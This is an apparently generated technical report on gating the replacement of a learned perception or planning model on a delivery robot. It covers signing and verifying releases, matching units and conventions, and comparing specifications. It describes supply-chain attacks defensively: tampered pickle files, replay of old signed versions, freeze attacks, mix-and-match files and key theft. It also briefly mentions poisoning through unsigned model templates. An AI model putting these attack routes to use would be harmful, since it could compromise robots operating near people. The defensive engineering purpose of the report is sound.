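# Admitting a new learned perception or planning model to a working robot: signature, interface, stop signal, determinism, shadow mode and live swap

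## Why replacing a learned model on a working robot needs gates

Many robots depend on learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. One model may detect obstacles in a camera image, and another may choose a path around them. Developers keep training these models after the robot enters service, and someone eventually wants to install a newer version. The model controlling the robot at that point is the incumbent, the newer model that may replace it is the candidate, and the decision to let the candidate into the running controller is admission.

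The simplest way to upgrade a learned model on a robot is to overwrite the old file and restart the robot. A more careful way is to put the new model through a series of gates, or checks it must pass before moving to the next stage. This report covers six gates: signature, interface fit, stop signal, determinism, shadow mode and live swap. Each has its own literature, but no published system seems to combine all six in this form, so the sequence is a design pattern rather than an industry standard.

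### The control loop

A mobile robot works in a loop. Sensors such as cameras, laser scanners and wheel counters measure the surroundings and the robot's own motion. The perception model turns those measurements into a description (a person two metres ahead, a wall on the left). The planner uses the description and the destination to choose a motion, typically a forward speed and a rate of turn. A low-level controller converts that choice into motor currents and corrects them when the wheels lag behind. The motors move the robot, the sensors measure the slightly changed scene, and the loop repeats. One pass through sensing, deciding and commanding is called a control cycle, tick or beat.

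Low-level loops run fast. In ros2_control, an open-source framework for robot controllers, the main loop reads states from the hardware, updates the controllers and writes commands back, by default 100 times a second. Learned models are often slower, and their computing time varies from one input to the next, while a controller needs its next input by a fixed deadline. *Physical AI*, a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), gives a time budget for any step that has to finish within the cycle:

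$$C_{\max} + B_{\max} + J_{\max} < T_{\text{deadline}} \le T_c$$

Here $C_{\max}$ is the longest time for computation, input and output, $B_{\max}$ the longest wait for other programs, $J_{\max}$ the largest variation in the step's start time, and $T_c$ the cycle length. A model that cannot keep to such a budget has to run outside the loop. A small executor then carries out commands it has already accepted at a steady rate while the model computes the next ones.

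The example from here on is an illustrative robot that carries parcels through an office building at up to 1.5 m/s. It runs perception and planning ten times a second, so each control cycle lasts 100 milliseconds, and the robot travels up to 15 cm in that time. Its wheel controller updates 100 times a second, or ten times per cycle. The operator wants to replace the obstacle detector and the planner with newer versions, which ship together and count as one candidate.

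When a learned model is replaced, earlier tests of the rest of the robot may no longer hold, even though nothing else has changed. *Harness Engineering for Physical AI* (Lee, Chae and Park, 2026) describes three ways a learned model inside the loop affects the rest of the machine. Its commands shift the robot's trajectory, its computing time shifts the schedule of other programs on the same computer, and the size of its messages shifts the load on the network. For example, a more accurate detector that needs an extra 30 milliseconds can make an unchanged program run late.

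Test evidence about one component or configuration also does not automatically apply to another, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts fine-tuning or replacing a model first in its list of changes that can void a safety claim without any obvious failure. *Physical AI* therefore treats the model's weights, its preprocessing, the adapter that translates its outputs into robot commands, the controller settings and the calibration as a single release. A change to any of them can invalidate an interface or timing assumption that earlier tests had established.

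A software update can make a working robot perform worse even when its hardware stays the same. Griffin (2021), in *Robot vacuums go out of control after software update*, reported that Roomba i7 and s9 vacuum cleaners began to bump into furniture and fail to find their charging docks after an update. The manufacturer, iRobot, said a fix might take several weeks. The report concerns a software update in general, not a model swap specifically.

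### Six ways a direct replacement can fail

If the operator of the delivery robot copies the new version over the old one and restarts, the robot may run the wrong file. A technician may have picked the version for a taller robot whose camera sits half a metre higher, or an intruder may have substituted a different file. Either file could load and run without an error message.

Even the right file may use different units from the robot. The wheel controller reads the planner's output in metres per second. If the candidate gives centimetres per second, a command for 0.5 m/s arrives as the number 50, and the controller drives at its 1.5 m/s limit. A format check passes the number because it has the correct data type. ROS 2, a widely used middleware that carries messages between a robot's programs, has message types that fix the format of a value, but Lee and colleagues point out that it has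 no mechanism for comparing each published output with a declared range. *Physical AI* warns of a similar fault, in which new weights are used with an old action convention and the robot makes an unintended movement.

Another fault lies in what the candidate cannot express. The incumbent may have an output that means "stop", which it raises when a coat over the camera leaves it without a usable image. A candidate whose only outputs are a speed and a rate of turn will produce some speed and some turn from the black image too. (Halting suits a wheeled robot on a level floor. Yang and colleagues note that an immediate stop can itself be hazardous for a robot that is balancing or bearing a load.)

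Some planners are also not repeatable because they draw random samples. The same recorded scene can produce a left turn on one run and a right turn on the next. An engineer investigating a collision then cannot re-create the decision that led to it, and passing a test once is weaker evidence of how the candidate will behave on later runs.

A candidate can also do well on every recording but badly in the building, perhaps because the recordings contain no glass doors or no low sun on a polished floor. *Physical AI* states a further limit of recordings, which is that an unchanged sensor log cannot establish how a changed model would perform in closed loop, where the model's outputs affect its later inputs. If the candidate had been steering, the camera would have recorded different images.

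Even a good candidate can cause trouble at the moment it takes over. Suppose the incumbent is driving the robot at 1.4 m/s and the candidate's first command is 0.6 m/s. If the robot obeyed within one 0.1 s cycle, it would decelerate at 8 m/s², about four fifths of the acceleration of gravity, and the parcels would slide off. *Physical AI* describes a runtime that applies a continuity rule before it switches from one set of commands to the next, because a direct handover can cause a jump in velocity, force or target position.

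*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of direct replacement into four classes: interface breakage, actions that existing safety policies do not cover, worse behaviour hidden by a better success rate, and loss of the ability to recover after a fault. These largely overlap with the six faults above, but they omit the wrong file and the jolt at handover. The gates here have no separate check on policy coverage. The closest is the person's approval, which the live swap requires separately for each model.

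The table matches each fault to its gate. Checks marked "Before" take place before the candidate receives live data on the working robot. They can run on a spare computer of the same type while the robot keeps delivering parcels with the incumbent model.

| Order | Fault | Gate | What the gate needs | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong file | Signature | The model file, its manifest (the signed description shipped with it) and a key that the robot trusts | Before |
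| 2 | Mismatched units | Interface fit | The manifest's inputs, outputs and rate, the robot's own specification, and sample inputs with known answers | Before |
| 3 | No way to ask for a halt | Stop signal | A declared stop output, inputs that ought to trigger it, and the robot's stopping mechanism | Before |
| 4 | Outputs that nobody can reproduce | Determinism | Recorded inputs, the model's starting state, a time limit and the robot's type of computer | Before |
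| 5 | Different behaviour on live input | Shadow mode | Live sensor data, the incumbent's outputs for the same cycles and a limit on divergence (how far the two may differ) | During, with the incumbent in control |
| 6 | Jolt at the moment of change | Live swap | Both models in memory, the robot's current motion, a limit on sudden change and a person's approval | During, between two control cycles |

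### Why the cheap checks come first

Comparing a model's specification with the robot's takes almost no time and doesn't require the robot to move. *Nautilus* (2026), a system for connecting learned policies to robots, includes a gate that compares four things: the names of the observations, their data types, the shape of the action and the control mode. Qin and colleagues timed each stage of their own pipeline in a simple simulated environment. The compatibility check took 0.06 milliseconds per candidate, isolated testing about 3 milliseconds and the shadow run about 4. With a physics simulator, the total rose to between 2 and 5 seconds. The difference is much larger on a real robot, because a shadow run covering a week of deliveries takes a full week. Qin and colleagues' pipeline therefore rejects a candidate with an incompatible interface before running the later stages.

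The gates are also in this order because several rely on the result of an earlier one. The interface check reads the manifest, which can't be trusted if somebody has tampered with it, so the signature check comes first. The determinism check has to come before shadow mode because shadow mode compares the candidate's output with the incumbent's. If the candidate's speed command varies by 0.2 m/s between runs on the same image, a 0.2 m/s difference from the incumbent may be noise.

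Exposure to harm also rises along the sequence. Yang and colleagues recommend this for evaluation generally, with each step more realistic and with greater physical consequences than the last. They also recommend using failures in the physical world to add new cases to earlier tests. For the delivery robot, this means a candidate that fails in shadow mode goes back to its developers, and the repaired file starts again at the signature check.

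The six gates supplement the developers' own testing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text on models trained by trial and error, describes a typical sequence: held-out test scenarios, simulator stress tests, replay in a software copy of the system, shadow mode, a limited trial with guardrails, and full deployment. A candidate model should have completed the first three steps before it reaches the robot. The first gates add a check on the specific file and its fit to the specific robot.

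Installing the candidate, watching it, and restoring the incumbent if performance drops may be simpler and faster than using gates, but even a perfect detector would react only after a bad version had controlled the robot. For the delivery robot, that means in a corridor with people in it. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested this policy by inserting deliberately worsened versions into a robot's software over 13 rounds of updates. The system installed every version and restored the previous one whenever performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It caught all three bad versions in three of four runs, but none in the remaining run, because every drop stayed within the 15% band. Four runs are a small sample, and a tighter band might have caught more bad versions but raised false alarms.

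### Why web practice does not carry over

Companies that run web services often replace software, and they have a well-tried way to limit the damage from a bad release. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's engineering handbook on running large services, defines canarying as deploying a change partially and for a limited time, and evaluating it. In the chapter's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests. If it receives all the traffic, the overall error rate is 20%. If it receives 5%, the rate is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, and engineers can compare the two versions before other users are affected.

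The method needs many largely independent requests and many copies of the service to share them. The delivery robot has one set of motors, and two versions cannot serve the same actuator at once, which Qin and colleagues name as a central difference from web deployment.

An alternative is to divide time and give the candidate 5% of the control cycles. At ten cycles a second, it would command the robot once every two seconds, and with the same 20% failure rate it would issue a bad command about every ten seconds. A collision caused by one of those commands could not be undone, whereas a user can reload a failed web page. The comparison between the models would also be useless, because at every cycle the command moves the robot and so changes the scene in which the other model has to act next. Google mentions a mild form of this problem in web services, where one version's response alters a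 client's next request and so disturbs the version that receives it.

Running the current model for a week and then the candidate for a week doesn't help much either. Google calls this kind of before-and-after comparison risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in the measurements. A Monday release, for example, may mean comparing a weekend with a working day. The delivery robot would meet empty corridors on Sunday and crowded ones on Monday, whichever model it was running.

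Shadow mode avoids this by giving both models the same input at the same moment. Web engineers do something similar with traffic teeing, in which they copy live requests to the new version and discard its responses. Google warns that teeing does not adequately reveal risk in systems that carry state from one request to the next. A moving robot is such a system, because its position depends on every earlier command. The live swap resembles a blue/green deployment, which keeps two complete installations and redirects traffic from one to the other. This takes twice the resources. A web company can rent more servers temporarily, but a robot has to fit both models on its onboard computer.

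An operator with a fleet can come closer to a true canary release by running the candidate model on one robot first. In a fleet of twenty identical delivery robots, that is 5% of the fleet, and the other nineteen provide a comparison over the same days. This is worth doing, and it limits how many robots a bad model can reach. But it doesn't protect people who share a corridor with the test robot, because the candidate issues every command on that robot.

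## Checking the signature: which file arrived, and from whom

The signature check guards against loading the wrong file. Before opening the candidate model, the robot confirms that the files on its disk match, byte for byte, what a known publisher released. It can do this without running the model or knowing what the model does.

### From hash to signature

A hash function $H$ turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. Changing one byte of the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest. If the publisher's file is $A$ and the file on the robot is $A'$, the robot computes $H(A')$ and compares it with the published $H(A)$.

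A digest on its own doesn't stop an intruder, because someone who can replace the model file can usually replace the digest stored beside it too. The publisher therefore signs with a pair of keys. The private key stays with the publisher and produces signatures. The public key sits on the robot and can check a signature but can't make one. For the delivery robot, the procedure looks like this:

1. The developers compute the digest of every file in the release.
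2. They list the digests in the manifest, together with the version number and the type of robot, and sign the manifest with the private key.
3. The robot downloads everything into a storage area that the controller never reads.
4. The robot checks the manifest's signature with the public key it already holds.
5. It computes the digest of each file and compares it with the manifest.
6. It compares the version, expiry date and robot type in the manifest with its own records.
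7. It loads the model.

If any step fails, the incumbent model keeps running and the robot does not open the candidate. The public key has to reach the robot separately from the release, or an intruder could supply a new model with a matching key. The Update Framework (TUF), a general specification for secure software updates, therefore requires client software to ship with its trusted root keys.

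Model publishers have a common format for steps 1, 2, 4 and 5. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature over a list of files, each with its hash. The list can include weights, configuration files and datasets. The signature is a separate file, so it can be added without repackaging the model. A publisher can use a bare key, a certificate from a company's own authority, or Sigstore, a signing service where the verifier specifies the identity it expects instead of holding a long-lived key.

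Signing models is more established than checking their signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that the chipmaker NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue with OMS, but that the check at download is still manual. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which hosts the OMS project, recommends checking the signature each time somebody uses the model, including when they select it for deployment. A robot should probably repeat the check at every start, because its disk may have changed since the last one.

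### Why the check comes before loading

Deserialisation is the process of rebuilding a working model in memory from the bytes stored on disk. Python's pickle format, which many machine-learning tools use, can store instructions as well as numbers, and the loading library runs those instructions while it rebuilds the object. A tampered file could therefore delete the incumbent or send commands to the wheel controller before the new model produces any output, so the signature has to be checked before loading. Formats that hold only numbers prevent this attack, but a file with the wrong numbers still loads without an error.

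*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a small Python library built around this order. Its loading function reads the manifest and checks its form, authenticates it if the user has supplied a key, and selects the loading library. It then confirms that the model file exists, compares the file's size and SHA-256 digest with the manifest, compares the installed software with what the manifest lists, and finally deserialises the model.

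The time the check takes is proportional to the file's size. With the file already in the computer's cache, Dhekne measured median times over three runs of 0.032 seconds for 10 MiB (a MiB is about a million bytes), 0.326 seconds for 100 MiB and 3.334 seconds for 1 GiB. A robot reading from slow storage would need longer. Even at the measured speed, a 500 MiB candidate takes about 1.6 seconds, or sixteen of the delivery robot's control cycles, so the check has to run outside the control loop.

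Dhekne also tampered with saved models in eight ways. The library authenticates manifests with an HMAC, a digest computed with a secret key that the publisher and verifier share. "Unsigned" in the table means nobody used such a key.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Model file altered, manifest untouched | Rejected |
| Digest altered in an unsigned manifest | Rejected |
| Model and unsigned manifest both replaced | Accepted |
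| Model's description altered in an unsigned manifest | Accepted |
| Signed pair replaced by an unsigned pair | Rejected |
| Pair replaced by one signed with an untrusted key | Rejected |
| Pair replaced by someone who holds the shared key | Accepted |
| Older, validly signed pair put back | Accepted |

All eight results, including the four acceptances, matched the prediction. They confirm that the library works as designed, but Dhekne warns against reading them as a detection rate.

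Forgery by a key holder matters most for a fleet. If twenty delivery robots share a secret key for checking signatures, a thief who extracts it from one robot can also sign models for the other nineteen. Public-key signatures prevent this because each robot stores only the public key, which cannot be used to sign.

### What the signature has to cover

The signature should cover everything that *Physical AI* counts as part of the release, from preprocessing to calibration, because the weights alone don't determine how a model behaves.

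Normalisation constants show why. Many models expect inputs rescaled to a standard range, so the preprocessing code subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each measurement $x$ and divides by a spread $\sigma$:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the developers trained the candidate on distances with $\mu = 4$ m and $\sigma = 2$ m. A person two metres ahead gives $z = -1$. Now suppose the robot has the correct weights but a normalisation file from a model for narrow warehouse aisles, with $\mu = 1$ m and $\sigma = 1$ m. The same person gives $z = +1$, which in the candidate's training data meant $4 + 2 \times 1 = 6$ metres. The planner therefore uses a distance that is four metres too long, and at 1.5 m/s the robot covers the real two metres in 1.3 seconds.

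Whether the signature check catches this depends on what the developers signed. If they signed only the weights, the check passes, and anyone with access to the disk could have made the switch. Signing each file separately doesn't help, because the warehouse file also has a genuine signature. TUF's *Security* page calls this a mix-and-match attack, in which the client receives files that never existed together in the repository. If one signature covers a manifest of the whole release, the warehouse file's digest doesn't match the manifest and the robot rejects the candidate.

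A signature cannot catch this mistake if the developers packed the warehouse file into the release before signing, because every digest will match. The robot then has to rely on the interface check, which runs sample inputs with known answers.

Partial signing is common. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and metadata around a model, which publishers often leave unsigned because they treat them as editable code. Signing the full bundle and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but the paper finds that this practice is rare on open model hubs.

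The robot may also run a different file from the one the developers signed. Engineers often quantise a model for a small onboard computer, storing each weight with fewer bits. The converted file has a new digest, so the original signature no longer applies. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) discusses this problem for language models. For the delivery robot, the simplest remedy is for the developers to convert the model themselves and sign the result.

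The software that runs the model also matters. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that current checks cover the model file but not the libraries and drivers around it. A manifest can at least record their versions. Dhekne tested this in fourteen scenarios, saving a model in one Python environment and checking it in another. In one, the checking library reported a change in scikit-learn from 1.5.1 to 1.5.2. In another, it correctly reported nothing when only six unrelated packages had changed. All fourteen results were as predicted.

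That is encouraging but of limited use to this robot. The library tracks nine packages for classical machine learning and data analysis, but not PyTorch or graphics drivers, which a camera-based detector is likely to need. By default, it also responds to a mismatch by printing a warning and loading the model anyway, so a robot should use the stricter setting, which refuses to load it. A changed version number is a good reason to repeat the tests, though it doesn't prove that the model will behave differently.

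The manifest also has to identify the target robot. If a technician picks the version for the taller robot by mistake, the signature check won't catch it, because the file is genuine and its signature is valid. Uptane, a standard that adapts TUF's approach to ground vehicles, uses two identifiers. A hardware identifier lists the models of control unit that can run the software, and a unit identifier, such as a serial number, specifies which individual unit should install it. Before installing, the control unit compares the hardware identifier with its own. With the same check, the delivery robot would reject the technician's file.

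OMS reserves a place for such extra fields, but in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues described support for them as still to come. An operator can instead put the robot's manifest in the release as an ordinary file, so that the OMS signature covers it along with the weights. The input and output declarations for the interface check can go in the same file.

### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose version 12 of the planner tends to miss glass doors and version 13 fixes the fault. An intruder who has kept a copy of version 12, with its manifest and signature, can offer it to the robot again. Every digest matches and the signature is genuine, so the intruder doesn't need a key. This is a replay, and it is the last case in the table of tampering tests. (TUF and Uptane call it a rollback attack. It has nothing to do with an operator's deliberate rollback after a bad swap.)

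The usual defence is to put a version number in each manifest and have the robot reject any number lower than the highest it has accepted. Uptane recommends a release counter of this kind for each software image. The number has to be in the signed part of the manifest, and the robot has to store the highest accepted number where an intruder can't reset it.

A version counter prevents the operator from sending version 12 again if version 13 turns out to be worse. The operator can go back only if the robot has kept its own copy of version 12 or the developers sign the old weights again as version 14. An attacker who has obtained signing keys can also release a file with an enormous version number, after which the robot treats every genuine update as out of date. To recover from this fast-forward attack in TUF, the repository's owners replace the affected keys, and clients then delete the version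 records that depended on the old ones.

An intruder who controls the network can keep presenting version 12 as the latest release, so that the robot is never offered version 13. TUF calls this a freeze attack, and a counter does not prevent it. As a defence, an automated process in TUF regularly signs a short statement that identifies the current list of releases and has an expiry date. If the newest statement the robot can get has expired, the robot may be missing updates, so it aborts the installation.

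Expiry dates depend on a trustworthy clock, because an intruder who sets the robot's clock back can make an expired statement look current. Uptane therefore requires a secure source of time. Expiry should block only new installations, because stopping the model already in use in the middle of a delivery would create a new hazard.

### Looking after the keys

All of this depends on the private key. Whoever steals it can sign any model, and the robot will accept the result as genuine. TUF starts from the assumption that thieves will sometimes succeed, and it divides the signing work between four roles so that one stolen key does limited damage:

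- Root keys sign the list of keys that are valid for every role.
- Targets keys sign the digests and sizes of the files.
- Snapshot keys sign a list of the file descriptions that belong together.
- The timestamp key signs the frequent statement about the latest snapshot.

The timestamp key has to be on a networked computer because it signs so often. According to TUF, its theft is a minor risk to clients. TUF recommends keeping the root, targets and snapshot keys offline, for example in special-purpose hardware. A role can also require several signatures. If a release needs signatures from two of three engineers, one stolen laptop isn't enough to forge it.

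To revoke a key, the holders of the root keys sign a new list without it. To replace root keys, enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new ones must sign the new list. In TUF's example, the old list requires two signatures and the new one three, so the new list needs at least two signatures from the old keys and three from the new. A robot that has spent a year in storage downloads each list it missed, in order, and checks it against the one before.

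Revoking a key protects a robot only after the robot receives the updated root list. An intruder who blocks the robot's connection can keep using a stolen key until the robot's current list expires. A shorter expiry period therefore gives better protection, but people have to sign new lists more often. If thieves obtain enough root keys to sign a new list, TUF advises assuming that they have already taken over the affected machines. The owners then have to deliver new keys by a separate route, such as sending a technician to load them onto a delivery robot by cable.

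Uptane adds a second check by splitting updates between two repositories. The Image repository holds the software and its signed descriptions, and people update it fairly rarely. The Director repository is automated and decides which vehicle should install which file. The vehicle's main control unit accepts a file only if both repositories list the same length and digests for it. An intruder who takes over only the Director can't introduce a new file, and the release counter and hardware identifier restrict which existing files the intruder can choose. The protection fails if the intruder controls both repositories, a case that Uptane's threat model excludes.

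An operator with twenty delivery robots may not be able to maintain the full arrangement. In a smaller version, the developers would sign each release with an offline key, and the fleet server would use its own key to sign the list of which robot gets which release. The operator would still need a tested way to replace either key.

### What a genuine file can still get wrong

If the private keys are safe, a valid signature shows that the files came from the key holder and haven't changed since they were signed. It doesn't show that the candidate drives well or that it is safe in this building. Dhekne warns that a successful check isn't evidence that a model is "benign, semantically correct, reproducible, or safe to execute". A model that was already malicious when its publisher saved it will pass every later signature check. Uptane's scope likewise excludes malware inside a trusted package.

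A signer could vouch for more than the bytes. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes this for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what a language model can do. Each skill's signed manifest lists the actions it may take, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, and carries one of four verification levels:

- **UNVERIFIED** is the default. A person has to approve every irreversible action.
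- **DECLARED** means that an authorised signer has examined the skill and attests that its effects stay within the listed actions.
- **TESTED** adds a trial with agents whose instructions push them towards destructive actions.
- **FORMAL** requires a machine-checked proof, which Metere calls aspirational.

A valid signature alone never raises a skill above UNVERIFIED. The loader also checks that the signer is authorized to attest to the level in the manifest, and any change to the skill's content voids the attestation. A robot operator could similarly use two keys, one for the developers to sign the files and one for a test team to sign a statement that the candidate had passed its simulator trials.

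The trial behind the TESTED level compares the log of approved actions with what changed on the computer. In 27,000 simulated runs, Metere found this comparison caught every injected fault and raised no false alarms. The faults were all of the four types the comparison is designed to catch, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Metere's company also makes the software used as the reference implementation.

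The comparison would work poorly for a planner. It checks which operation acted on which target and ignores the content, so a skill approved to add one line to a file could add a different line and still pass. A planner repeats the same operation on the same target, sending speed commands to the wheels, so the comparison would not distinguish a safe command of 0.5 m/s from a dangerous one of 1.5 m/s.

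Metere also leaves open how to remove a skill that is already running when its signer loses trust. This is harder on a robot. If the operator learns during a delivery that someone stole the key used to sign the current planner, the robot needs another trusted model ready to take over, or a safe way to stop, before it unloads that planner in a busy corridor.

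## Checking that the model fits the robot's interface

A correctly signed candidate model can still use different units from the robot or need a different camera image. The interface check compares the candidate's inputs and outputs with what the robot supplies and expects. It covers both format, which is how the numbers are named, arranged and stored, and meaning, which is what they stand for. Software can read most of the format from the model file, but it needs a declaration or a test to establish the meaning.

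### Format and meaning

For the delivery robot, the main properties might look like this:

| Level | Property | What the robot expects | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Names | `speed` and `turn_rate` | The second output is called `yaw_rate` |
| Format | Shape | An image of 640 × 480 pixels | An image of 320 × 240 pixels |
| Format | Data type | 32-bit decimal numbers | 8-bit whole numbers |
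| Format | Message type | A velocity command | A list of points to drive through |
| Format | Rate | Ten outputs a second | Five outputs a second |
| Meaning | Units | Metres and radians per second | Degrees per second |
| Meaning | Sign | A positive turn goes left | A positive turn goes right |
| Meaning | Channel order | Speed, then turn rate | Turn rate, then speed |
| Meaning | Coordinate frame | Positions measured from the robot's centre | Positions measured from the camera |
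| Meaning | Absolute or relative | The speed to reach | The change from the current speed |
| Meaning | Delay | A command takes effect in the next cycle | The developers trained for a two-cycle delay |

A robot arm also needs a gripper convention, such as whether 1 means open or closed.

Suppose the wheel controller takes the turn rate in radians per second, but the candidate model outputs degrees per second. To follow a gentle bend at 10 degrees per second, the candidate outputs 10. The name, shape, data type, message type and rate are all correct, so every format check passes. The controller then treats the 10 as radians per second. One radian is about 57 degrees, so the robot is commanded to make more than one and a half full turns every second.

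A limit of 1 radian per second would catch that command, but not the small corrections that keep the robot straight in a corridor. The controller would read a correction of 0.5 degrees per second as 0.5 radians per second, which is within the limit but 57 times too strong. The opposite mistake, where the candidate gives radians to a controller that expects degrees, is harder to catch because the numbers are too small to exceed any limit. The robot then turns 57 times too slowly and can't follow the bend.

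Mistakes of this kind occur in widely used software. In *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 121 bugs in how parts of a robot work together, drawn from ten open-source projects. They attributed 17 to misuse of an interface. In 13 of these, the sender left out a field or filled it in wrongly, and in the other four the receiver made a wrong assumption about the data. Some bugs in other categories also concerned what the data meant. One steering controller treated a position command as a velocity command, and a controller for wheeled robots calculated the robot's rate of turn with the wrong sign. The sample came from a keyword search of closed bug reports, so it is weak evidence of how common such faults are.

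### Why a wrong meaning raises no error

A motor controller typically receives a short array of numbers. Any array of the right length with values in range is a valid command, and the array doesn't indicate which units or sign convention the sender used.

The *ActionShift* benchmark (Attri, 2026) measures what happens when only these conventions change. In its four simulated tasks, a robot arm picks up, pushes, pulls or stacks cubes. A program between the policy (a trained model that chooses the robot's actions) and the controller can change seven things: channel order, signs, scale, absolute or relative targets, coordinate frame, delay and gripper convention. The policies, arm, cubes and physics stay the same.

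When Attri gave an adapter the hidden convention so that it could correct the outputs, picking and pushing policies that had learned by trial and error succeeded in every episode of the main test set. Without the correction, they succeeded in less than 1%. Policies that had learned by imitating demonstrations started lower, at 58% and 67% on two tasks, and fell to about 0.3%. The simulator reported no fault in such cases, and Attri writes that the policy "acts confidently and wrongly".

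When each command took effect two to four steps late, the policies mostly failed even with the full convention available. Success rates were 2.7% for picking, 15.3% for pushing, 32.2% for pulling and zero for stacking. New policies that Attri trained with varying delays reached 53% for picking and 42% for pushing. Software can reverse a wrong sign after training, but a policy may need retraining to cope with a delay. The delivery robot travels 30 cm during a two-cycle delay at full speed.

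Attri also tested whether software could work out the convention by itself. An adapter made six small test movements, compared the arm's response with a list of nine possible conventions, and corrected the outputs to match the most likely one. Success at picking returned to 98.7%. With only a general description of the possible changes, the adapter reached 45.8%, and a later version reached 71.5%. This would be a poor substitute for an interface check on the delivery robot, which would have to make its test movements among people. Asking the developers which convention they used is safer.

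These results come from simulation and a single-author preprint, and most of the adapter figures are based on two hidden conventions per task and test set. The main rates also measure combinations of changes, so they don't show how much harm a wrong sign or scale does alone.

A less drastic error can be almost as damaging. Many policies produce outputs on a standard scale, and the robot's software converts them to physical units with statistics from the training data. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, analyses a common form of this conversion:

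$$a = q_{01} + z\,(q_{99} - q_{01})$$

Here $z$ is the model's output, $a$ is the physical command, and $q_{01}$ and $q_{99}$ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the commands in the training data. Suppose these percentiles are 0 and 1.4 m/s for the delivery robot. An output of $z = 0.5$ then means 0.7 m/s. With percentiles of 0 and 2.8 m/s from a faster warehouse robot, the same output becomes 1.4 m/s, which is double the speed but still below the delivery robot's 1.5 m/s limit.

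This matters for upgrades because developers may recompute the statistics when they retrain a model on new data. *FAN* (2026), a paper on continual training, notes that such a change alters the physical meaning of a prediction. An operator who installs the new weights but keeps the old statistics would create this fault.

Tai tested the effect of using the wrong statistics on recorded demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. He converted the recorded movements to the standard scale, converted them back with statistics from a related dataset, and replayed them. In one group of tasks, all 28 demonstrations succeeded with the right statistics, but only two did with the wrong ones. In another group, success fell from 26 out of 26 to zero. Larger errors did not always cause more failures. One set of wrong statistics shifted the commands by 0.132 on average and left five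 successes out of 28, while another shifted them by 0.152 and left eight. An operator should therefore reject any unexplained difference in the statistics rather than set a tolerance.

Tai's figures may overstate the failure rate, because a replay can't correct itself as a live policy might. But the policies in ActionShift received fresh readings at every step and still failed, though under more drastic changes.

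### Limits that ROS 2 can state but not enforce

Some of these errors would show up if the robot compared every output with a stated limit. Lee and colleagues propose that each learned model should come with three declarations:

- The output region is the range of values the model may produce, such as a speed from 0 to 1.5 m/s.
- The inference budget is the computing time the model may use for each output.
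- The operating regime is the set of conditions in which its outputs stay trustworthy. In their example, the model produces a score for how unfamiliar its input is, and the score must not exceed 0.7.

ROS 2 lets developers declare limits of this kind, but it checks ranges only when somebody changes a setting, such as the maximum speed, not on each output. It can also report that a message missed its deadline, but the deadline setting doesn't reserve the computing time needed to meet it. Developers therefore write their own checks for each robot.

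Lee and colleagues want the middleware to do this work through three mechanisms. Projection checks each output before the middleware sends it, then passes it on, drops it or repeats the last accepted value. Isolation reserves computing time and network capacity together, and rejects a model whose declared needs don't fit. Transfer hands control to a tested fallback controller when the model breaks its declared limits, and hands it back once the model is reliably within them again.

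They argue that one layer should host all three because separate checks can each miss the same danger. On the delivery robot, the planner might correctly choose 1.2 m/s for an empty corridor but take 300 milliseconds to do so. The speed is within range, and the scheduler only records a late task. By then the robot has travelled up to 45 cm, and someone may have stepped into its path.

This position paper includes no prototype or experiment. Lee and colleagues leave open how much delay the checks would add to a controller running 1,000 times a second, and how long a model should stay within its limits before it regains control. A simple range check run ten times a second should add negligible delay.

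A bigger weakness for the delivery robot is that the middleware would enforce the declarations without checking that they are correct. The sample profile in the paper allows a forward speed from 0 to 1.5 and a turn rate from −1 to 1 but doesn't give units, so a candidate that outputs its turn rate in degrees per second could come with the same profile.

### Comparing the specifications

The test can begin before anyone loads the model, by comparing the candidate's manifest with the robot's specification. Tai recommends that the manifest record the conversion statistics, the number of outputs, whether commands are absolute or relative, the control rate and how long the robot holds each command. For some policies he adds image preprocessing and camera orientation. The delivery robot's manifest should also give the unit, sign and coordinate frame of every value. A missing field should count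 as a mismatch, because a blank unit can't be compared with the specification.

Bellicoso and Wollschläger (2026), in *Exploy*, provide a concrete example of an interface that checks itself. Exploy is an open-source toolkit that saves a trained policy in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and runs it on a robot. The RAI Institute's *Controller Tutorial* describes the start-up:

1. The controller reads the required update rate from the model file.
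2. It matches the model's inputs and outputs, by name, to the robot's sensors, commands and motors.
3. It calls a set-up function for each match. If the robot lacks a required sensor, start-up fails with an error message.

Checks continue while the robot runs. In the tutorial's example of a custom input, the cycle fails if the data isn't the length the model requires. The sample program counts the failure and continues, so an operator would still have to decide what a real robot should do when a cycle fails.

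Exploy also puts some of the meaning into the names. An input whose name ends in `lin_vel_b_rt_w_in_b` is a body's linear velocity relative to the world, expressed in the body's own coordinate frame. This makes a mismatch between frames easier to detect, but start-up still succeeds if a programmer connects the input to a function that returns the velocity in the world's frame.

An input can also disappear without causing a mismatch. The RAI Institute's *Exporter Tutorial* explains that if a developer connects an input incorrectly, the exporter leaves it out of the saved model and prints only an informational message. The remaining inputs may then all match, but comparing the full list of inputs with the manifest would expose the missing one.

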